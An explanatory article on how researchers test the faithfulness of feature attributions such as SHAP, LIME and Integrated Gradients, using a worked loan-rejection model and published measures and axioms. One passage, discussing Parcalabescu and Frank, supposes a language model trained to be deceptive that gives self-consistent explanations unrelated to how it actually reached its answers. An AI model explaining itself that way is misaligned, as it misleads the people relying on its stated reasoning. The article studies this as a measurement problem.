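# Faithfulness of feature attributions and the tests researchers use in place of an agreed definition

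## What a feature attribution says about a model

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of a machine-learning model's input, that records how much each part mattered to one output of the model. The parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a news story or the entries on a loan application. People want attributions because large models are too complicated to understand by reading them, and a doctor, a lender or a developer may need to know what a particular prediction was based on. An attribution is faithful if its scores match how much each feature actually mattered to the model's output. Researchers have not agreed on a condition that every faithful attribution meets and every unfaithful one fails, so they use a range of partial tests instead.

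Here, a model is a function that takes an input and returns a number, called the score, such as the probability that a scan shows a tumour. If there are several classes, the score is usually the one for the predicted class, and that class stays fixed while the features vary. A post-hoc explainer is a method that explains what a trained model does without changing it. Feature attributions are the most popular type of explanation these methods produce.

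Most explainers also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, base this need on how people ordinarily assign blame, which is by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For an image model, they suggest a black image.

### A loan model and five explainers

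Suppose a lender's model scores the case for rejecting an application. It adds 4 points if the applicant has both a short credit history and high utilization (most of their available credit is already in use), but nothing for either alone. It adds 3 points for delinquency (missed payments) and 2.5 for inquiries (a run of recent requests for credit). An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5, and the baseline, an applicant with none of them, scores 0. The numbers are adapted from an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

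The simplest explainer is leave-one-out, which resets one feature to its baseline value, keeps the others, and records how far the score falls. Resetting the applicant's short credit history lowers the score from 9.5 to 5.5, so credit history gets an attribution of 4. The same calculation gives 4 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Start from the baseline applicant and switch the four features to the real applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch raises the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average rise over all 24 possible orders. In half of the orders utilization is already in place when credit history arrives, and the switch adds 4; in the other half it adds nothing. The average is 2, and the same holds for utilization. Delinquency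 adds 3 and inquiries 2.5 whatever the order. In general, for *d* features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all features and *v(S)* is the model's score when the features in *S* have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

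| Feature | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| High utilization | 4 | 2 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 13.5 | 9.5 |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley-based explainers, and proved that SHAP values are the only scores of a certain kind that satisfy a short list of axioms. Calculating these values exactly requires the model's score for every subset of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, most SHAP software estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

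Other explainers use the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as one feature changes very slightly. In a linear model the gradient is the feature's coefficient, so multiplying it by the feature's value is a natural first attempt at an attribution for a deep network. This attribution can be badly wrong where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan describe a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the entire output.

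Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x* and multiplies the result by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, as Shapley values do.

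*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which takes a random sample of inputs near the one in question and fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for them. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Because the sample is random, the coefficients carry some sampling uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

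To apply gradient methods to the loan model, we let each feature vary smoothly from 0 to 1 and write the "both present" rule as 4 times the product of credit history and utilization. Gradient times input then gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, the same as leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gives 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, the same as the Shapley values. A plain linear fit like LIME's can match either list or fall between them. If each sampled neighbour keeps each of the applicant's four features with probability *p*, credit history and utilization each get 4*p*, which is 2 when *p* is 0.5 and 3.6 when *p* is 0.9. These matches don't hold for every model. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley method splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated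 Gradients and report this case, concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

The choice could matter to the applicant, because lenders in the United States must give the principal reasons when they reject someone. A notice listing two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries if the lender ranked features by Shapley value, but credit history and utilization if it ranked them by leave-one-out score. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, if the utilization figure was a clerical error, the Shapley notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would take 4 points off the score. But leave-one-out counts the same 4 points twice, which is why its column adds up to 13.5 for an applicant who scored 9.5. It can also miss features that matter. If the model added a penalty when *either* of two problems was present, and an applicant had both, removing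 only one would leave the penalty in place, so leave-one-out would give both a score of zero.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents what the model does, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Choosing between two attributions by asking which makes more sense therefore tests their plausibility, not their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg ask the reader to imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the judge would confidently base a decision about someone's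 liberty on a false account, whereas an explanation that looked like nonsense would at least make the judge cautious.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need them. For the same reason, people cannot write a set of correct explanations in advance to test against. Annotators can say which features *ought* to matter, but the model may well ignore those features, especially when its prediction is wrong, and an explainer has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

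Some researchers have scored image attributions by the share that falls inside a box drawn by hand around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a model may also use the surroundings. In their example of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaves. The box test lowers an attribution's score for marking the leaves, even if the model does use them and the attribution is therefore accurate.

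An explanation can help people do their jobs even if it is entirely unfaithful to the model, so measuring usefulness does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's output when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve. The highlights would still have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

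### Two uses of "necessary" and "sufficient"

A condition is necessary for something if the thing never holds without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing. Having four sides is necessary but not sufficient for being a square. Having four equal sides and four right angles is both, so it can serve as a definition.

A condition on an attribution can be necessary for faithfulness, sufficient for it, or both. Suppose the loan application also has a box for the applicant's postcode, which the model ignores, and everyone accepts that a faithful attribution must give the postcode a score of zero. That condition is necessary, so an attribution that gives the postcode 2 points is unfaithful. Both columns of the table meet the condition once they gain a zero for the postcode, but so does a list that gives credit history 100, utilization −7 and everything else zero, which nobody would defend.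 An attribution can therefore meet a necessary condition and still be unfaithful. A condition that was both necessary and sufficient would completely specify faithfulness, because it would sort every attribution into faithful or unfaithful.

A feature can also be necessary or sufficient for an output. It is necessary if changing it alone would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it fixed would preserve the output whatever the values of the other features. Suppose the lender refuses any application that scores above 6. The applicant's short credit history is then necessary for the refusal, because without it the score is 5.5. Delinquency is not necessary, because without it the score is still 6.5. No feature is sufficient by itself. Yet delinquency's Shapley value, correctly calculated, is the highest of the four.

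*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) uses counterfactuals, altered copies of an input that receive a different output, to test whether the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were necessary or sufficient for the prediction. On three datasets about income and credit, they were often neither. On two of the datasets, changing features outside the top three produced more counterfactuals than changing any of the top three did. This is a good reason not to assume that changing a high-scoring feature will change the decision. It does not follow that the attributions were unfaithful, unless a faithful high score has to mean that such a change will alter the decision.

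### Disagreement on real models

The loan model is a toy example, and its numbers could have been chosen to make explainers disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often explainers disagree in practice in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; final version 2024). They began by interviewing 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all of the data scientists thought it pointless to compare raw scores from different methods. They considered explainers to disagree when they picked different top features, ranked them in a different order, or gave the same feature opposite signs.

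The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The six models ranged from logistic regression to an image network, and the four datasets covered criminal risk scores, credit, news and photographs.

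For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly reversed order (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. On news text, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

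Disagreement is common but not universal, and it depends on what counts as a feature. Some pairs of methods, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, agreed strongly on the tabular data. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, since both start from the same gradients. LIME and SHAP disagreed in a hospital case from Mothilal and colleagues, where a model with over 200 features predicted which patients would be admitted. LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, while SHAP ranked demographic features highest. An analyst checking the model for bias would probably get quite different impressions from the two methods.

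Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 practitioners and academics pairs of explanations selected to conflict, and asked which they would rely on. About half had also taken part in the earlier interviews. About a third of the reasons participants gave were that one explanation fit their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. Another third concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had come out. Of the fourteen participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven resolved them by personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The sample was small, but the participants knew the field.

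When two attributions differ, researchers usually can't check them against the true scores, because only somebody who already understood the network could supply those. An attribution that looks odd may be wrong, or it may accurately describe an odd model. Researchers use tests of faithfulness instead, but two tests can rank the same pair of attributions in opposite orders. The loan model suggests that understanding the network would not always solve the problem. Its whole formula fits in a sentence, and both columns of the table follow from it without error, yet the formula does not determine whether the faithful score for a short credit history is 4 or 2.

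## Why a definition of faithfulness leaves choices open

Researchers mostly define a faithful explanation in the same words, as one that accurately reflects the reasoning behind a model's prediction. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas that researchers attach to such phrases and found that papers use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) starts from much the same wording and still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions.

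Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the wording relies on knowing what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes, and nobody has defined either.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Without a definition, researchers have tested for properties that they think a good explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg sorted these tests by the assumption each one needs. They don't endorse these assumptions, any of which can be false.

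The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, an explainer that gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions is unfaithful. Researchers have built such pairs by training a second model to copy the first one's predictions while producing different explanations. The assumption also supports a simpler test for explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a small decision tree fitted to a neural network. The tree is unfaithful wherever its decisions differ from the network's.

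Networks trained on clock arithmetic show how this assumption can fail. Their task is to add two numbers and wrap around at some limit, as when 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier work had found networks that place the numbers around a circle and add the two angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks of similar structure often learn a different algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle and then doubles the angle of the midpoint. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out how the two algorithms score a candidate answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b*:

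$$\text{clock: } \cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \bigl|\cos\bigl(k(a-b)/2\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

Here *k* is the angle between successive numbers, and each network uses several such circles. Both scores peak at the right answer, so the networks agree on the sum although they compute it differently. The pizza score has an extra factor, which shrinks when *a* and *b* lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. So whether the two networks "make the same predictions" depends on whether we compare their answers or their scores.

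The *prediction assumption*, which applies the same idea to one model and two inputs, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It supports a test in which researchers change the input slightly, check that the output barely changes, and count any large change in the explanation against the explainer. But a lender's model could use only delinquency for applicants earning under $50,000 and only inquiries for everyone else. If two applicants had both problems and earned $49,900 and $50,100, the model would reject both, and a faithful attribution would have to give a different reason for each.

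The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It supports erasure tests, in which deleting the features that an attribution ranks highest should change the output and deleting the lowest-ranked features should not. The loan model violates the assumption because credit history's contribution depends on utilization.

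A failed test can therefore mean either that the attribution is unfaithful or that the assumption is false for this model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explainer will fully satisfy the assumptions, which is partly why they prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews the existing evaluation methods and demonstrates a series of logical traps by experiment. It urges researchers to stop trying to improve results on unreliable evaluations.

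### Infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Measures with exact formulas might seem to avoid the vagueness of the wording. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution *φ* as a prediction of how the model's score *s* will change when the input changes. If *I* is a random perturbation subtracted from the input *x*, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

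For the loan model, where every feature is either present or absent, infidelity compares the sum of a group of features' attributions with the actual fall in the score when that group is removed. The difference is squared, then averaged over groups. Attributions with lower infidelity count as more faithful.

Yeh and colleagues also proved that the distribution of *I* determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. If we remove one feature at a time, leave-one-out is best. If we change one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the gradient is best. If we remove random groups, with weights that favour very small and very large groups, Shapley values are best. If we move the whole input to the baseline in one step, all attributions whose scores add up to the total change in the model's output, including Integrated Gradients, are equally good. The researchers see this as an advantage,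 because one formula covers many explainers and suggests new ones, such as a method for images that removes random squares instead of scattered pixels. But it also means that infidelity can't settle whether leave-one-out or Shapley values are better, because the result can depend on which perturbations someone chooses.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmarks for language models, proposed two measures for a selected set of features *R*, such as the words that an explainer highlights in a film review:

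$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

The input $x^{\setminus R}$ lacks the selected features, and $x^{R}$ has only those features. The selection counts as more faithful if its comprehensiveness score is high, meaning that removing it greatly reduces the model's confidence, or if its sufficiency score is low, meaning that the selection alone preserves most of that confidence. (Sufficiency here does not mean a sufficient condition for faithfulness.) Deleting words can leave text unlike the model's training data, which makes a drop in confidence harder to interpret.

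An attribution gives every feature a score, so researchers must choose how many of the top features go into *R*. DeYoung and colleagues suggested using the average number of words that human annotators had marked in the same dataset. This makes a measure meant to describe only the model depend partly on human highlighting habits. They also tried averaging the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. They didn't claim to have found the best measures, and called measuring faithfulness "an open question".

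### Scoring the loan model

For the rejected applicant, the leave-one-out list is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, and the Shapley list is 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. The applicant's full score is 9.5. The model is so small that we can compute everything exactly.

| Measure | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | More faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one feature removed at a time | 0 | 2 | Leave-one-out |
| Infidelity, all four removed at once | 16 | 0 | Shapley |
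| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 4 | 3 | Leave-one-out |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | 4 | 5.5 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness, top three | 7 | 9.5 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, top feature | 9.5 | 6.5 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, top two | 5.5 | 4 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, top three | 2.5 | 4 | Leave-one-out |

Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by exactly the leave-one-out amounts, so that list has no error. The Shapley list is off by 2 points each for credit history and utilization, so its squared errors of 4, 4, 0 and 0 average 2. Removing all four features at once lowers the score by 9.5. The Shapley list predicts this exactly, while the leave-one-out list predicts 13.5, an error of 4 and a squared error of 16. No attribution can have zero error on both versions, because the one-at-a-time version requires scores that add up to 13.5 and the all-at-once version requires scores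 that add up to 9.5. Any list that adds up to 9.5 gets a perfect result on the all-at-once version, even one that gives all 9.5 points to inquiries.

For the other two measures, leave-one-out ties credit history and utilization for first place. Removing either one loses 4 points, compared with 3 for delinquency, the top Shapley feature. But either one alone adds nothing, so keeping only credit history loses the full 9.5 points, whereas keeping only delinquency loses 6.5. With two features selected, leave-one-out picks credit history and utilization, and removing both still loses only 4 points. Removing the two Shapley picks, delinquency and inquiries, loses 5.5. Averaged over selections of one, two and three features, the Shapley list does better on both measures. A researcher who tested only the top feature would report that each list does better on one measure.

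Suppose the rule instead adds the 4 points once if the applicant has a short credit history, high utilization, or both. The total is still 9.5. Leave-one-out now gives 0, 0, 3 and 2.5, because removing either of the two problems leaves the other, which is enough to add the 4 points. The Shapley values don't change. Whichever of the two features is added first contributes the 4 points, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each still gets 2.

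Infidelity is still 0 and 2 for single removals and 16 and 0 for the full removal, although the leave-one-out list now falls short of the total by 4 points instead of overshooting it by 4. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can no longer distinguish the lists, since both rank delinquency first and inquiries second. Yet the best feature to rank first still depends on which of these two measures is used. Credit history would be the best single choice for sufficiency, since keeping it alone preserves 4 points, but useless for comprehensiveness, since removing it alone doesn't lower the score.

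A leave-one-out score of 0 is correct if it means that fixing this problem alone would gain the applicant nothing, but badly misleading if it means that credit history and utilization didn't matter, because together they account for 4 of the 9.5 points. The Shapley score of 2 reflects the 4 points the two features share, but an applicant can't tell from it whether fixing one problem would take off all 4 points, as in the original model, or none, as in the altered one.

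### Comparisons, an assessment rule and an aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues give a general account of where such disagreements come from. They describe a measure of faithfulness as a combination of three choices, which they call a faithfulness specification:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,\bigr]$$

Here *e* is the explanation, and the distribution *ν* supplies the comparisons *ω*, each of which pairs the original input with an altered one. The assessment rule *ℓ* determines which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines the results into one number. They rebuilt eight published measures in this form, and each rebuilt version ranks every pair of explanations in the same order as the original.

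| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Perturbations from a chosen distribution | Small squared gap between predicted and observed change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of fixed size, set to the baseline | Larger attribution totals going with larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Large fall | One comparison |
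| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features replaced at random, in growing numbers | Large fall | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Large change, up or down | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Small fall | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | High score | Weighted average |
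| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all the other features | Small change, up or down | Average |

They also proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features that gives an input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They evaluated three attributions, using single-feature removals for infidelity and the top two features for the other measures.

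| Attribution | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one measure, and any two measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The model is also fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

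Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because researchers share an incomplete requirement for faithfulness and complete it in different ways. They also consider whether researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness, or are measuring one agreed quantity with some error.

The case against measurement error as the cause of the disagreement is strong, because every figure for the loan model is exact and the measures still disagree. They define different quantities, so better estimates would not bring them into agreement. The researchers also argue that the measures do not reflect rival concepts of faithfulness, because all eight judge accuracy in the same way, by checking a claim about the model against the model's scores at the original and altered inputs. The measures differ in the content of that claim and the range of cases it covers.

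They add an argument that doesn't depend on the eight measures. Scores can be accurate only if they make a definite claim, and a bare list of scores can be read as making several. It may predict what happens when each feature changes, rank the features, or pick out the top few. "Removing the short credit history alone lowers the score by 4" and "credit history adds 2 points on average over all the orders" are both true of the original loan model. The two lists therefore don't conflict once each number is stated with its claim.

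This seems right to me as a diagnosis of the loan model, but it has a cost.

If the explainer's own definition supplies the claim, then any explainer that computes its definition correctly is faithful, and requiring faithfulness rules out little except bugs and sampling error. The claim has to come from the explanation's use instead. Shanklin and colleagues derive it this way, looking for example at what a credit rejection notice is meant to do for the applicant. Subhash and colleagues contrast two uses. Someone who plans to act on a list of features needs every feature on it to work, whereas a scientist looking for leads in a model of protein interactions may accept some false leads to avoid missing real ones. Even when the use is known, part of the claim may remain undecided. Shanklin and colleagues don't decide, for instance, whether the choice of baseline is always part of the claim or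 sometimes just part of the measuring procedure.

### Behaviour and internal computation

All eight measures use only the model's outputs, but the common wording refers to its reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of outputs do not measure faithfulness. They study the written explanations that language models give for their own answers. One test they discuss inserts words into a question. If the answer changes and the model's explanation doesn't mention the new words, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

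Parcalabescu and Frank call this a test of self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might produce its answer and its explanation through separate internal pathways and still be consistent, especially if its training had made it deceptive. They compare such tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours, waiting for a contradiction, and would prefer something closer to a lie detector, which picks up internal signs that the suspect can't easily suppress. They also consider their own measure a test of self-consistency. It compares the Shapley values of the input words for the answer with those for the explanation.

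The existing tests gave widely differing results on 11 open models and five tasks. Tests of behaviour built on different choices would also disagree, so this doesn't show that the existing tests miss the internal computation. The argument about separate pathways is stronger.

It needs some adapting for feature attributions, because an outside method computes them and the model does not write them. The altered loan model shows that internal computation can matter here too. Suppose the lender's program checks credit history first, adds 4 points if the history is short, and checks utilization only if the history is not short. For our applicant, this program never reads the utilization figure. A second program checks utilization first and, for the same applicant, never reads the credit history. The two programs return the same score for every possible applicant, so no measure in the table can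 distinguish them. Yet someone who wanted to know which entry the program had used would need a different attribution for each. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that two scientific models can agree on every input but differ in internal structure, and that their agreement gives no information about that difference.

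The internal view is therefore a rival concept, and Shanklin and colleagues mention it as an example of what a rival would look like. They find no such rivalry among their eight measures, but their framework is limited to measures that depend on the model only through its scores, which excludes the internal view. Their conclusion holds for measures of behaviour, and they limit it to roughly that scope.

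The definition would still be incomplete if researchers could look inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank concede that even with access to a model's parameters, it is unclear how far the pathways for answer and explanation could diverge before the explanation stopped being faithful. The clock and pizza networks raise the same difficulty. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite their low-level differences. Whether the two networks reason in the same way therefore depends on the level of description, which the phrase "true reasoning" doesn't specify.

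Recent papers on language models' own explanations differ on whether to define faithfulness by the model's behaviour or by its internal reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses an explicitly behavioural definition, under which a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This leaves open which inputs count as related and who the observer is. *RFEval* (2026) defines faithfulness by the model's internal reasoning process, but measures whether the stated reasoning and the answer take a consistent position, and whether replacing the reasoning changes what follows. Both are properties of the output, so the results are evidence about behaviour.

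### Two formal definitions

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose that two properties capture faithfulness. *Consistency* means that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. *Sufficiency* means that if an explanation given for one input also applies to another, the other gets the same prediction, whatever its own explanation is. If a model labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should label every photograph with a zebra "savannah", including one whose official explanation is a baobab tree. For a predicted class *f(x)* and an explanation *e(x)*, the two properties are probabilities:

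$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(f(x')=f(x) \mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr)$$

$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(f(x')=f(x) \mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr)$$

The distribution *μ* describes the inputs the model will receive in use, and the choice of distribution can change the ranking of explainers. Dasgupta and colleagues divided a dataset about people's incomes into two populations with different shares of high earners. Anchors, an explainer that gives if-then rules, was the most consistent of four explainers in one population (0.93), and SHAP was the most consistent in the other (0.89). The researchers accept this dependence, and suggest that an explanation of an animal recognizer can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

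The definition is harder to apply to feature attributions. An if-then rule clearly applies to some inputs and not to others, but it is unclear when a list of scores computed for one applicant applies to another. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assess feature scores by consistency alone, leaving out the other half of their definition.

Consistency measures how well someone could guess the prediction from the explanation, and this favours some interpretations of a score over others. In the altered loan model, the lender rejects applicants who score above 6 points. An applicant with a short credit history, high utilization and delinquency scores 7, and one with delinquency alone scores 3. Leave-one-out gives both of them the list 0, 0, 3 and 0, although the lender rejects only the first. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its values add up to the model's score apart from a fixed constant.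 But an explainer that always assigned the whole score to inquiries would be perfectly consistent for the same reason, so perfect consistency doesn't make an attribution faithful.

A definition can also leave open when two explanations count as the same. SHAP's consistency is 1 by definition, yet the researchers' estimates on six datasets were between 0 and 0.03, because hardly any two inputs had identical SHAP values. Rounding the values to a single digit raised the estimate to 0.95 on the income data but left it at 0 on a chess dataset. Keeping only their signs gave 0.68 on the income data and 0.33 on the chess data. The researchers also proved that when every explanation is unique, a finite sample may not be enough to distinguish a perfectly consistent explainer from one whose consistency is 0.5.

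*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents another approach, called FANS, which defines a feature's importance as the probability that perturbing it is a necessary and sufficient cause of a change in the prediction. This definition concerns causes of the model's output, so it does not give a necessary and sufficient condition for faithfulness.

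The motivating example for FANS is a model that returns 1 if the first feature exceeds the second by more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The model ignores a third feature. When all three features equal 1 and the baseline is all zeros, removing any combination of features leaves the output unchanged, so standard methods can give both the first and third features a score of zero. FANS also examines nearby inputs, where changing the first feature may alter the prediction but changing the third never can.

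Let *A* be the event that we perturb a given group of features, and *B* the event that the prediction then changes by more than a threshold *c*. The probability of necessity, PN, applies to cases where both events happened, and is the chance that the prediction would have stayed put without the perturbation. The probability of sufficiency, PS, applies to cases where neither happened, and is the chance that the perturbation would have changed the prediction. FANS combines them:

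$$\mathrm{PNS} = \mathrm{PN}\cdot P(A,B) + \mathrm{PS}\cdot P(\text{not }A,\ \text{not }B)$$

This number depends on several choices. The user needs a baseline, which Chen and colleagues pick according to the type of data. They perturb each feature in the group with a probability of 0.5. "Not perturbing this group" could mean many things, and they take it to mean perturbing all the other features. Under the definition, the threshold *c* and the neighbourhood size should maximise the probability, but in practice Chen and colleagues set both by rules of thumb. The threshold can greatly affect the result. In the loan model, removing delinquency lowers the score by 3, which counts as a change if *c* is 2 but not if *c* is 3.5.

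Chen and colleagues evaluated FANS with infidelity and several removal tests, which differ in what they change and what counts as a good score. FANS ranked first or tied for first on all of these tests, across six datasets of images and graphs. On the one dataset where the researchers knew which features should matter, it ranked third of eleven methods at finding them.

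## What axioms and theorems settle

Measures of faithfulness can disagree even when every calculation is exact, so some researchers have tried to determine by proof which attributions are good. They begin with axioms, which are properties that an explainer must have whatever model it explains. If everyone accepted a list of axioms as necessary, and only one explainer satisfied all of them, an attribution would be faithful exactly when that explainer produced it.

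Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because they distrusted experiments. When an attribution did badly in a test, they couldn't tell whether the result came from a flaw in the attribution method, strange behavior in the model, or the model's response to altered inputs.

### Six axioms

Let $\phi_i(f)$ be the score that an explainer gives feature *i* of a model *f*, at an input *x* with baseline *x′*.

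| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the total change in the output | $\sum_i \phi_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Sensitivity | If *x* and *x′* differ only in feature *i*, and their outputs differ, feature *i* gets some credit | $\phi_i(f) \neq 0$ |
| Dummy | If *f* never depends on feature *i*, that feature gets no credit | $\phi_i(f) = 0$ |
| Symmetry | If swapping features *i* and *j* never changes *f*, and the two have equal values in *x* and equal values in *x′*, they get equal credit | $\phi_i(f) = \phi_j(f)$ |
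| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores | $\phi_i(af+bg) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(g)$ |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with the same output for every input get the same scores | $f = g \Rightarrow \phi_i(f) = \phi_i(g)$ |

Completeness guarantees sensitivity, because if only one feature has changed, that feature must account for the whole change in the output. Leave-one-out satisfies every axiom in the table except completeness, so the choice between leave-one-out and Shapley values depends on whether a faithful attribution has to be complete. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as an insurer does when setting premiums. That is a good reason to want completeness when dividing up the loan applicant's 9.5 points, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to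 know what correcting one entry would do.

Implementation invariance rules out some explainers that work backwards through a network's layers. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of Deep SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, applied to a model that multiplies three features. Each feature equals 1 and has a baseline of 0. If the network multiplies the first two features and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives the three features scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although both networks compute the same product.

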